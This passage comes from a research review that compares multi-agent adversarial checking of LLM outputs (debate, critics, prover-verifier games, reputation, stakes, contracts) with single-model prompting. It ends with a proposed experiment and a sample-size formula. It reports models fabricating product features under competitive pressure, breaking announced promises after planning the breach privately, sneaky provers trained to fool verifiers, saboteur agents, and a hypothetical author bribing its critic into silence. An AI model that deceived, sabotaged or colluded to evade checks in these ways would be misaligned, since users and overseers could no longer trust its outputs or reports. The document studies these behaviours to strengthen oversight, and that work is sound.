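The design then works in rounds. Testers write tests from the specification without seeing any patch. Coders never see the tests and learn only the numbers of the tests their patch failed. Once every patch passes all the tests accepted so far, the testers propose new ones. The orchestrator runs each test about 20 times on each patch, so that a test that fails at random isn't mistaken for one that divides the coders. If too many patches keep failing a tester's proposed tests, the orchestrator sets that tester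 aside and tries its tests again in later rounds, in case the patches have improved. When no tester can find another test that divides the coders, a person judges the result.

Nobody tells the agents that they are playing a game or that other agents exist. The payoff is only what the orchestrator keeps and discards, which avoids the weakness of points promised in a prompt and leaves the agents no score to manipulate.

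The rule for rejecting tests as too hard depends on the coders making different mistakes. Suppose five coders each have a 20% chance of writing a patch that lets in requests with no password field, and a tester writes a test that exposes this bug. The orchestrator rejects the test if more than 40% of the patches fail it. If the coders' errors are independent, no patch has the bug 33% of the time. One or two patches have it 61% of the time, and the orchestrator accepts the test. In the remaining 6%, three or more patches have it, and the orchestrator rejects a valid test. But if the coders always make the same mistake, all five patches have the bug 20% of the time, and the orchestrator rejects the test whenever the bug occurs.

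Neither the testers nor a single model's separate test-writing threads see the patches, so neither can target weaknesses in them. The proposal reports no empirical validation, and its stated limitations are that it may assume too much independence between agents and that its thresholds are guesses. In theory, it solves the problem of the test that always fails, but it is unknown whether it catches more bugs than separate test-writing threads from one model.

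### Opponents that training produces

The opponents described so far were ordinary models given instructions. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training opponents instead. Two copies of a model argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

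The paper supports this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single proof can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters who both play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

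A board game shows why the opponent helps. Proving that the first player can force a win means finding an opening move that works against every reply, then an answer to each reply, and so on through a tree far too big to check. A debate follows only one path through the tree. The debater who claims a win makes a move, the opponent picks the most damaging reply, and they continue until the judge can see who has won. If both play optimally, the debater who claims a win succeeds exactly when the claim is true. The claim that no request gets in without the right password is similar, because a critic can refute it with one counterexample.

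The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move. Language models often don't, and telling one to attack an answer doesn't change that. The theorem also concerns what a weak judge can verify with the debaters' help, not what the debaters can work out themselves, so it doesn't conflict with the proofs that a single transformer can reproduce a game.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate with a weaker judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a passage that the judge had not, and they argued for opposing answers to a question about it. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with only one debater. The models are now several generations old, but the result is still a good example of an opponent helping. The setting favoured debate, though, because the judge could learn about the passage only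 from the debaters. In the login game, every agent can read the bug report, and a program determines the verdict.

Prover-verifier games train the checker along with the model that writes the solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a small verifier learns to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A helpful prover is rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. The rewards have a real effect on the adversary here, because each success changes its parameters. But the method needs problems with known answers, which are much easier to find in school mathematics than in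 software security.

Newer results don't clearly favour an adversarial critic. According to Wynn and colleagues, *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to answer and another to criticise, and it beat earlier debate methods without such training on reasoning tests. The two models collaborate, so the gain doesn't depend on the critic benefiting when the other model fails. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), presenting debate as a shared task with supportive criticism improved error detection at the same token budget. If that result holds more widely, a critic may need to be separate and skilled more than it needs an opposing interest.

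Developers can also train a model against an opponent and then deploy the model alone. Any resulting gain in reliability comes from the opponent, even though users run a single model. Evidence from adversarial training therefore supports the idea that an opponent improves a model, but it doesn't show that the opponent has to be present each time the model answers. It also gives little support to the claim that prompting alone is enough, because the improvement came from training.

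### What an external verifier changes

An external verifier can make revision safe at accuracy levels where discussion alone would do harm. For the group that was 90% accurate, a test suite that accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones turns the loss of 2.5 points into a gain of about 1.4.

The tests don't have to be very good. If a is the share of good changes that the verifier accepts, the round helps as long as the share of bad changes it accepts is below

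(r/s) × ((1 − p)/p) × a.

In this example the limit is 4 × (1/9) × 0.9, or 40%. A test suite that lets through a third of the bad changes would still leave the group slightly better off. The verifier has to be stricter when the author is more accurate.

A single model can run the same tests on its own changes, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi requires any fair comparison to give both systems the verifier. The audit found that one published result favouring multi-agent systems, a gap of 96.5% to 57.0%, came from systems with unequal access to tools, so it can't show how much the agents contributed.

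Some evidence suggests that agents benefit less from a verifier when they communicate. *The Interaction Tax* (2026), by Ann, Liu and Tan, examined tasks scored by a verifier and, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, found that interaction was a disadvantage when budgets were equal. Only one attempt has to pass the verifier, so it helps to have varied attempts, and agents that read one another's work tend to produce less varied ones.

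However, a verifier can only run the tests it is given, so a critic could still help by supplying better ones. Suppose the tests that a single model writes for its own patches catch 60 of 100 known bugs, and tests from a critic that reads the patches catch 75, using the same compute and without blocking more good patches. The critic would then be worth having. But if separate threads of the single model, working from the bug report alone, also catch 75, the critic adds nothing beyond what writing more tests would.

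Many tasks, such as writing a legal opinion or a business plan, have no test suite to check the answer, so a person or another model has to decide whether to block it. A model checker may share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the answer, in which case its approval is weak evidence that the answer is right. Adversarial checking is easiest to justify for software, although a single model can use the tests there too. It is hardest to trust on questions where only another model's judgment is available.

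## Testing whether reputation and binding commitments add anything

In the login game, an author whose patch fails loses its stake, and its next claim counts for less. Neither rule requires a critic, since an orchestrator could keep the same record on a single model and deduct the same points. We can therefore test what reputation and commitments add separately from the critic.

### What a reputation needs

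A reputation needs an identity that lasts from one task to the next, outcomes that reveal who was right, and a consequence for the agent's next answer. An agent's identity consists of a model and a prompt, so its record may no longer apply after the developer switches to a newer model or rewrites the instructions. Outcomes are plentiful when a test run settles each case, but some bugs in a login patch are discovered only months later, if ever.

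A developer can implement the consequence in a prompt, in the orchestrator or in training. For example, the developer can write "agent 2 passed the tests on 14 of its last 20 patches" into the prompt of the model that makes the final decision, or the orchestrator can weight the agent's vote by its record.

Suppose the agents vote on whether a patch is safe, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the agents make independent errors. The best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is its log-odds,

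w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the first agent votes "safe" and two of the weaker agents vote "unsafe", the first agent wins by 2.20 to 0.81. This is the right outcome, because the chance that the first agent is right and both others are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%, while the chance that it is wrong and both others are right is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%. The probability that the patch is safe is therefore 80%. Six of the weaker agents would have to agree to outvote the strong one.

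An equal vote among these three agents is right about 79% of the time, and the weighted vote 90%. But the weighted vote here always follows the best agent, so a developer who knew the agents' records could use that agent alone and avoid running the other two. If the two partners were right 80% of the time, the group would be right about 93% of the time, but an equal vote would do just as well. Weights help mainly in larger and more uneven groups. Correlated errors make them less useful, since two agents that always make the same mistakes should share a single weight of 0.41.

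The orchestrator can also record outcomes incorrectly. If it does so at random 20% of the time, the 90% agent appears to be right 74% of the time and the 60% agents 56%. Their weights shrink to 1.05 and 0.24, but the strong agent still outvotes two weak ones. Random noise therefore weakens a reputation without reversing it. Biased feedback is more dangerous, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the weak agents may give them the better record.

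### A record that another model reads

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested reputation as text in a prompt. A model read several peers' answers to a question, along with their answers to five earlier questions, and then gave its own answer. The prompt did not mark which of the earlier answers were right, so the model had to work that out.

At first, the peers' track records made little difference. Zhou and colleagues trained small models alongside one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles on the test questions. A model that relied on the record should have followed the peer that was now wrong and done much worse. But when Qwen2.5-3B was shown the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on a mathematics test and rose slightly on a coding test. The model was apparently evaluating the current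 answers and ignoring the record.

To fix this, they split the task into two calls. In the first, the model reads only the history and writes a profile of the peers' reliability. In the second, it reads that profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the coding test from 50.0% to 75.7% when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

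The main experiments used four peers. In the deceptive version, one peer was always right and three defended wrong answers with subtly flawed reasoning. In the honest version, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. The table averages results for six larger models, from Qwen3-30B to Gemini 3 Pro, that were not trained for the task. The peers showed their reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

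| Peers and questions | Model alone | With peers' answers | With peers' answers and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 83.9% | 93.1% |
| Deceptive, GPQA | 83.3% | 80.8% | 87.9% |
| Honest, MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| Honest, GPQA | 83.3% | 89.2% | 89.6% |

The profile raised scores by seven to nine points when peers were deceptive but by less than two points when they were honest. The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro and 90.0% on GPQA. With honest peers, a developer who used the records to find the best peer and asked only that peer would therefore have done about as well as with the full system.

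Once the models did use the record, it could mislead them. When the trusted peer was wrong and a distrusted one was right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A second weakness is that the model grades the peers' earlier answers itself. If it can't tell which were right, it has no good way to tell which peers are reliable, and this is most likely on the hard questions where it needs help.

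### Scores from a judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, had a separate judge keep the record. Their main experiments used five copies of a small model, two of which tried to answer correctly while three had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Every agent started with the same credibility score. After each question, GPT-4o mini graded the team's answer on a scale from −1 to 1 and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. The program then updated each score:

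new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade),

where η sets how fast scores change. If η is 0.2 and an agent's contribution is 0.5, a perfect team answer raises a score of 0.5 to 0.55 and the worst possible answer lowers it to 0.45. The rule penalises influence on a bad answer, so an honest agent can lose credit because its team failed.

The scores influenced the team's final answer in two ways. In one, a coordinator model read them before writing the answer, so the prompt supplied the reputation information. Adding the scores changed accuracy by −7 to +51 points compared with the same coordinator without them, depending on the model, the test and which agents could communicate. Most changes were gains of 5 to 20 points.

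In the other, the agents didn't communicate, and the program used the scores as weights. It represented each answer as a list of numbers, took a weighted average of the lists and chose the answer closest to it. For Llama-3.2-3B, this gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and 5.8 points on a harder mathematics test. These gains were smaller than most of those with the coordinator, but this doesn't show prompts work better than weights, because only the coordinator's agents could mislead one another first.

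A plain majority vote did surprisingly well even though most of the team were saboteurs. It came second to credibility scoring on multiple-choice questions and beat it on GSM8K. The saboteurs sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helped the vote. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that credibility scoring fell behind on GSM8K because the judge made mistakes when dividing credit for a long chain of reasoning.

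Worse feedback greatly reduced accuracy. The Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% when the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. Even GPT-4o mini was a poor judge of code. On 50 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, one Llama agent was right 32% of the time before any communication. The team with credibility scores was right 16% of the time when its agents were connected in a chain and 12% when they were connected randomly.

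For a login patch, the orchestrator could run tests instead of asking a judge, which should make the record more dependable. If there is no test, the developer needs a judge that is better than the agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving the judge the whole task might then make more sense.

### Penalties based on noisy complaints

Those two systems use a record to decide whom to believe. A reputation might also change how an agent behaves, if the agent acts to protect it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a simulated marketplace where 30 language-model merchants wrote product listings and competed for buyers. A merchant could attract more buyers by inventing a feature, such as waterproofing. Under competitive pressure, various models did this in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest.

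The platform couldn't check the claims. It received only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. After each round it lowered a merchant's rating by

c × (1 + λ × rating) × max(0, complaint rate − τ),

where c sets the overall severity, the rating runs from 0 to 1, and τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. With about 5% of satisfied buyers complaining by mistake, Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5%, so that an honest merchant would normally lose nothing. They set λ at about 3.6, which made the same excess of complaints cost a merchant with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. The reason for the difference is their assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about such a seller is likely to stand for more deception.

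Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. The rule protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants with low ratings. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. With the same generic reflection note in their prompts, merchants whose ratings could fall invented about as many features as merchants whose ratings stayed high.

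They became more honest only when the orchestrator added a more specific note after a round in which the merchant's rating fell. The note reminded the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider any behaviour that might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of added features that were false dropped by about 60 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining in every round how fabrication would hurt ratings and sales worked much less well, and about half of the added features were still false.

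Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must experience a penalty, not just be told about it, for the penalty to change its behaviour. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the note is also just text that the model reads. They mention that showing a version of the note in every round made the merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The right wording therefore seems to work without a penalty, which favours prompting. The orchestrator's contribution was to show that wording only to merchants whose ratings had fallen.

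Elsewhere in the study, of six ways of prompting for honesty, only a warning about the penalty made a substantial difference. It cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 72% and Gemma-3-27B at 81%.

The marketplace rule still works when some complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues calculated the share of buyers misled by a merchant that fabricates just enough to keep its complaint rate at τ, the rate that the platform forgives. In the original setting, the share is 2.3%. If mistaken complaints quadruple to 20% and the platform raises τ to match, the share rises to 12.5%. The penalty stops working when misled buyers complain no more often than τ.

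These merchants had a reason to lie, but the model that wrote the login patch does not. Its patch lets in requests with no password field because the model misread the bug report. A penalty may discourage claims that a model could recognise as false, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. At best it might lead the model to check its work more carefully, which the marketplace study didn't measure.

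### Sealed answers and stakes

"Commitment" can mean that an agent submits its answer before seeing the other agents' answers, puts up a stake that it loses if its answer is wrong, or enters a contract that the orchestrator enforces.

Sealing the answers prevents the copying that can weaken a vote. It requires only an orchestrator that collects every answer before passing any of them on. Self-consistency already works this way, because each sample is generated independently. But an agent that can't change its answer also can't correct a mistake. Choi and colleagues locked in agents' answers during a debate, and accuracy rose well above that of a plain vote only when they used an answer key to choose which answers to lock.

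Stakes are more complicated, because a badly designed stake rewards exaggeration. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, avoids this by squaring the difference between the reported probability and the outcome. Suppose the author believes that its patch is safe with probability p but reports q. It pays (1 − q)² if the patch turns out to be safe and q² if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is

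p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The author's report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p, so the author does best by reporting its confidence honestly. An author that is 70% sure has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same author would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so it would do best to exaggerate.

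The Brier penalty also gives the author a reason to investigate. If one more test would leave it 95% sure that its answer is right or 95% sure that it is wrong, running the test lowers its expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.05. This is the best theoretical argument that a stake could make answers more accurate as well as better calibrated.

But the argument assumes an author that tries to minimise its penalty. A model with fixed parameters can respond only to text about a penalty, and whether it does has to be tested. Wynn and colleagues, for example, promised points for right answers, but this had no clear benefit. Training on the Brier score is different because each penalty changes the model's parameters.

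The orchestrator can use the reported probabilities even if the stake has no effect on the model. If 70% of the patches a model rates as 90% likely to be safe turn out to be safe, the orchestrator can treat later reports of 90% as 70%. This correction combines the model's stated confidence with its track record, and it works for a single model.

### Betting with imaginary money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a small pilot in which the stakes existed only in the prompt and the output format. Six models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which of the six had answered each question correctly. They saw the question and a short description of each model, but not the models' answers.

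In the control runs, the predictors answered yes or no. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency called LLMCoin on each prediction, starting with a balance of a million. A right prediction won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it. Each predictor completed three runs of each kind, with four rounds of 25 questions per run. Between rounds, it received the results and, in the betting runs, its new balance.

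The bettors' predictions were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% in the control runs, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.089). The bettors improved by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 2.9 points in the control runs (p = 0.011), but they had started about four points lower, so part of their larger improvement was catching up.

Predictions with larger stakes were right more often. Those with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, while 168 of the 170 with stakes of at least 40,000 were right. The payoffs alone don't explain such finely graded stakes. To maximize expected winnings at even odds, a bettor should put the maximum on its surest predictions until its money runs out, and the minimum on the rest. The models seem to have set their stakes according to their confidence instead of working out the most profitable bets.

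However, the predictors' confidence may have depended more on which model was answering than on the question. Four of the six models had answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two only 22% and 38%. A predictor that always bet on the strong four and against the weak two would have been right 86% of the time, so much of the improvement during the betting runs may have come from learning that rule. One prompt also described the predictor as a careful forecaster, while the other described it as an expert gambler. The control runs never asked for a confidence level, and simply asking for a percentage might have produced an equally useful signal.

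The result weakly favours the single-model side. Each predictor worked alone, and a few changes to its instructions and output format were enough to produce the signal. The pilot also shows why a program should enforce the limits. In three of the nine betting runs, the model staked about 0.2% more than it had.

### Promises that agents can break

In the games that Shi and colleagues studied, agents could break their announcements without penalty. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It broke 15.3% in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the six games, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agent had already described the breach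 in its private plan more than 90% of the time.

Breaking a promise wasn't always selfish. In all-Llama groups, agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had kept their word.

The agents also had a form of reputation. After each round, they saw what everyone had announced and done, rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and received those ratings before planning again. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of theirs in all ten rounds, even though they rated one another as untrustworthy.

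In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both models soon began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and kept ordering it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while their payoffs stayed the same. A good record of keeping promises therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. Similarly, an author that submits bad patches can earn a good reputation by honestly reporting low confidence in each one.

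The record also failed to protect an agent that believed the others' announcements. One Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds. The gap was slightly wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work.

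### Contracts that the orchestrator enforces

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making it in players' interest to cooperate, including enforced contracts. Six models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The scores below are averages over all models and games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

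| Arrangement | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once, with no history | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | Partners change each round, and agents see their partner's past actions and those of earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, shorter record | Partners change each round, and agents see only the partner's own past rounds | 0.321 |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partners and see their past actions | 0.587 |
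| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can remove the temptation to act selfishly. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

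The agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, the group voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. One good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, and the orchestrator then made the payments automatically. With a mediator, each agent still had to choose to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts.

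Reputation lagged even though Tewolde and colleagues proved that selfish but rational agents could use it to sustain cooperation. The models didn't use the record as the theory requires. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought no reward. A longer record didn't help and may have made things worse, though the margins of error on the two reputation scores overlap. As in the first experiments by Zhou and colleagues, supplying a record was not enough to make a model use it well.

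All these scores measure cooperation rather than correctness, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would write a better patch. Cooperation between an author and a critic may even be harmful. Suppose the critic earns one point for exposing a bug and the author loses three. The author could offer the critic two points to stay silent, and both would be better off. An orchestrator that enforced such a contract would make the login game less reliable. The binding rules should therefore be between each agent and the orchestrator, which acts for the developer, and the agents shouldn't be free to trade points with one another.

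### Which effects need a second agent

A weighted vote needs at least two agents with different track records, which usually means different models, prompts or tools. But the orchestrator can weight their votes without letting them communicate, so the advantage of weighting doesn't depend on a debate or a critic.

Contracts and mediation help only when agents' interests conflict. A single model writing a patch has no partner to exploit or share expenses with, so these mechanisms don't help it. The large gains in *CoopEval* are useful to a developer who has already decided to use several agents with separate goals, but they give little reason to prefer such a system to a single model.

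An orchestrator can do most of the rest with a single model working alone. It can seal answers, refuse a second submission, enforce a betting limit, correct the model's stated confidence using past results, or add a reminder after a failure. These rules support the game's case against relying on prompting alone, since a model can break a rule in its prompt but can't override the orchestrator. They aren't evidence against using a single model.

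A prompt can reproduce some of the effects without enforcement. Asking for stakes produced a useful confidence signal in the LLMCoin pilot, and describing the penalty made two of the four marketplace models noticeably more honest. The split prompts in *Epistemic Context Learning* helped a model use a record it had otherwise ignored, although that record was about other agents.

It is still unclear whether a reputation or a stake makes an honest agent more likely to be right. The 2.4-point gain in the LLMCoin pilot may be luck. If an author has misread the word "empty", a test that sends a request with no password field would probably help more than a larger stake.

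## Designing an experiment that would settle the question

Each experiment described so far tests only part of the dispute. A single experiment on software tasks like the login patch could test all of it in six steps.

1. Choose the models, tools, tasks, margins and the resource to match, and publish the plan before running anything.
2. Have one team tune the single-model system and another tune the game, on practice tasks and with equal budgets.
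3. Freeze both systems and run each one against a copy of itself, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Run every version of both systems on the same new tasks, several times each.
5. Score the results with hidden tests that no system could run while it worked.
6. Apply the decision rules in the published plan.

Money is probably the best resource to match, because it is what a developer hopes to save by using a single model. A shared spending limit isn't enough, since a system may not use all of it. Under the 960-token limit that Hu and colleagues set, voting used a median of 26 to 117 tokens on MuSiQue, depending on the model, while debate used a median of 422 to 518. Experimenters should therefore keep adding samples to the single-model system until it has spent at least as much as the game.

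Either every version gets the same tool for running tests, with the same limit on its use, or none does. Running the main comparison with and without the tool would show whether the game's advantage depends on it.

### The arms and their predictions

An arm is one version of a system in an experiment. This experiment needs the following arms:

- one thread with the best prompt its team can write, which thinks, runs tests and revises until the budget runs out
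- many separate threads, some writing patches and others writing tests, with a fixed rule that picks the winning patch
- the whole game simulated in one context, where one model writes the author's patch, the critic's attack and the score
- the same game with the author and the critic in separate contexts
- the same game with a neutral reviewer, who has a separate context but no reward for finding errors
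- a placebo game, in which the author receives criticism of a different patch
- the same game with a critic from another company's model
- the game with reputation switched on and switched off
- the game with stakes that the orchestrator enforces, and with stakes that only the prompt describes

Some of these need further controls. A second model might help even if the two models never communicate, so the mixed game needs a companion arm in which a fixed rule selects among the outputs of separate threads from both models. The placebo messages should match the real ones in token length and come from code with different file and function names. The critic shouldn't be able to score with an impossible test, and the Dixit rule or something like it could prevent this. The arm with described stakes needs a version in which the model is simply asked for a percentage, a control the LLMCoin pilot lacked.

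| Comparison | What it tests | What the game's defenders expect | What the single model's defenders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game against the best single-model arm | Whether a single model can match the game | The game leads by more than the margin | The single model stays within the margin |
| Many threads against one prompt | Whether computation alone improves reliability | A small gain | A gain about as large as the game's |
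| Separate contexts against the simulated game | Whether the critic must work without the author's reasoning | Separate contexts catch more bugs | Little difference |
| Rewarded critic against neutral reviewer | Whether adversarial pressure matters | The critic finds more real bugs | Little difference, or more false alarms |
| Real against placebo criticism | Whether the content of the messages matters | Real criticism does better | Little difference if the author can run its own tests |
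| Critic from another model against one from the same model | Whether shared errors limit the critic | The other model catches more | Separate threads from both models do as well |
| Reputation on against off | Whether a track record improves later answers | A gain once the record has built up | Little difference |
| Enforced against described stakes | Whether a commitment has to bind | Enforced stakes do better | The description works as well |

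Comparing separate contexts with the simulated game is the most direct test of the claim that a prompt can't replace a second agent. Both arms use the same instructions, turn order and test results. They differ in whether the critic can see the author's reasoning and in whether the orchestrator or the model keeps the score. The orchestrator could keep the score in both arms, so that only the critic's access to the author's reasoning differs.

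Reputation and stakes can't affect the first task in a series, because there is no record yet and no stake has been lost. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) gave a customer-service agent access to a record of earlier failures, which was empty on the first attempt at each of 100 tasks. On that attempt, the versions with and without the record were identical, yet one scored 10 points higher than the other in the first run of the experiment. The gap disappeared in the second run. An experimenter can therefore measure the effect of chance on tasks attempted before the record has any entries, and look for the effect of reputation only in later tasks. This leaves fewer tasks to analyse. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy restricted their comparison in this way, the versions gave different results on only 8 to 17 tasks, too few for a conclusion.

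### Tasks that could separate the two sides

Easy coding questions with all the evidence in the prompt would test only part of the dispute. Five kinds of task are worth including, and the experiment should report results for each separately, because an average could hide a large advantage on one kind.

In the basic task, every agent gets the same bug report and code, so if the game clearly outperformed the single model, that would mean it makes better use of the same evidence.

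In a split-evidence version, one agent sees the code and another sees the server settings. The single-model system should get both in one context if the task's rules allow it. If the rules forbid it, for example because the settings are confidential, a win for the game is still a useful result, but it comes from access to evidence and not adversarial checking.

A third kind of task starts from a draft in the model's own earlier reply. Half the drafts contain a planted bug and half are correct, so the experiment can measure both missed bugs and false alarms. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment that shows why both measures are necessary. GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, accepting 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejecting one of the 55 valid ones. If the plans had been all valid or all invalid, a checker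 could have scored perfectly by giving the same verdict every time.

The fourth kind uses a prompt that hints at the answer the user wants, such as "confirm that this patch is safe", alongside the neutral and opposing versions that Allen and Peterson suggest. The critic has to receive the same wording as the author. If it gets a neutral version, the game may do better because of a prompt that the single model could also have used.

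The last kind of task is a series of ten changes to one program, in which some bugs cause failures only several changes later. Reputation and stakes take time to have an effect, and a series of changes provides that time. The series also tests whether a single model can use its own record equally well.

### Hard tasks and current models

Benchmarks that both systems nearly always pass can't show which is more reliable. Suppose the game gets 97% of tasks right and the single model gets 95%. A two-point margin would count them as equally reliable, even though the single model fails five times for every three failures by the game. If the game got 99% right, a single model with twice as many failures would score 98% and still count as equally reliable.

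Current models have reached this point on many tasks. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that involve more than text, compared Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. All four scored between 95.2% and 96.4% on its easier part. On the harder part, Opus 5.5 scored 53.0% and Astra 50.2%, and both Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon beat Astra by more than chance could easily explain. A game would therefore have room to help on the harder part.

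If experimenters choose hard tasks by keeping those the single model failed in a trial run, the game will look better because the tasks were selected against the single model, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. *MKA* avoids this by sorting tasks with a panel of models that it then leaves out of the comparison. The panel could also use the stability score from Wu and colleagues, which they propose for finding the parts of a saturated benchmark that are still informative.

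The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tasks. In the audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, multi-agent systems built on small open models trailed sampled or budget-matched baselines by 9.0 points on average, while those built on commercial models trailed by 3.4. We would expect the opposite if games simply became less useful as models improved. The two groups come from different studies and tasks, so something other than the models may explain the difference. Either way, results from an eight-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to results from a frontier model.

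The newest models in that audit are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. *MKA* includes current frontier models, but it runs each one once per task in the same software, so it ranks models and doesn't compare a single model with a multi-agent game. The main comparison should use at least two current frontier models from different companies. Adding one small open model would help connect the results to earlier work.

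### How many tasks the experiment needs

The claim that prompting alone is as reliable as the multi-agent game is a claim of non-inferiority, which the usual test for a difference can't establish. Small experiments often find no significant difference between two systems because they have too little data to detect one. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out prompting being less reliable than the game by more than a chosen margin.

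Both systems attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks on which they disagree carry information about which is better. Give each task a score of +1 if only the single model gets it right, −1 if only the game does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy. If the systems are equally accurate, the variance of the scores is d, the share of tasks on which they disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two models. With the margin m in place of the gap and a one-sided test, it becomes

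N = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m².

Here z₁ is 1.645, for a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the single model non-inferior when its true deficit equals the margin. The other value, z₂, is 0.842, for an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict when the systems are equally good. With a margin of two points and 10% disagreement,

N = 2.487² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,546.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the margin and on how often the systems disagree.

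| Disagreement | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
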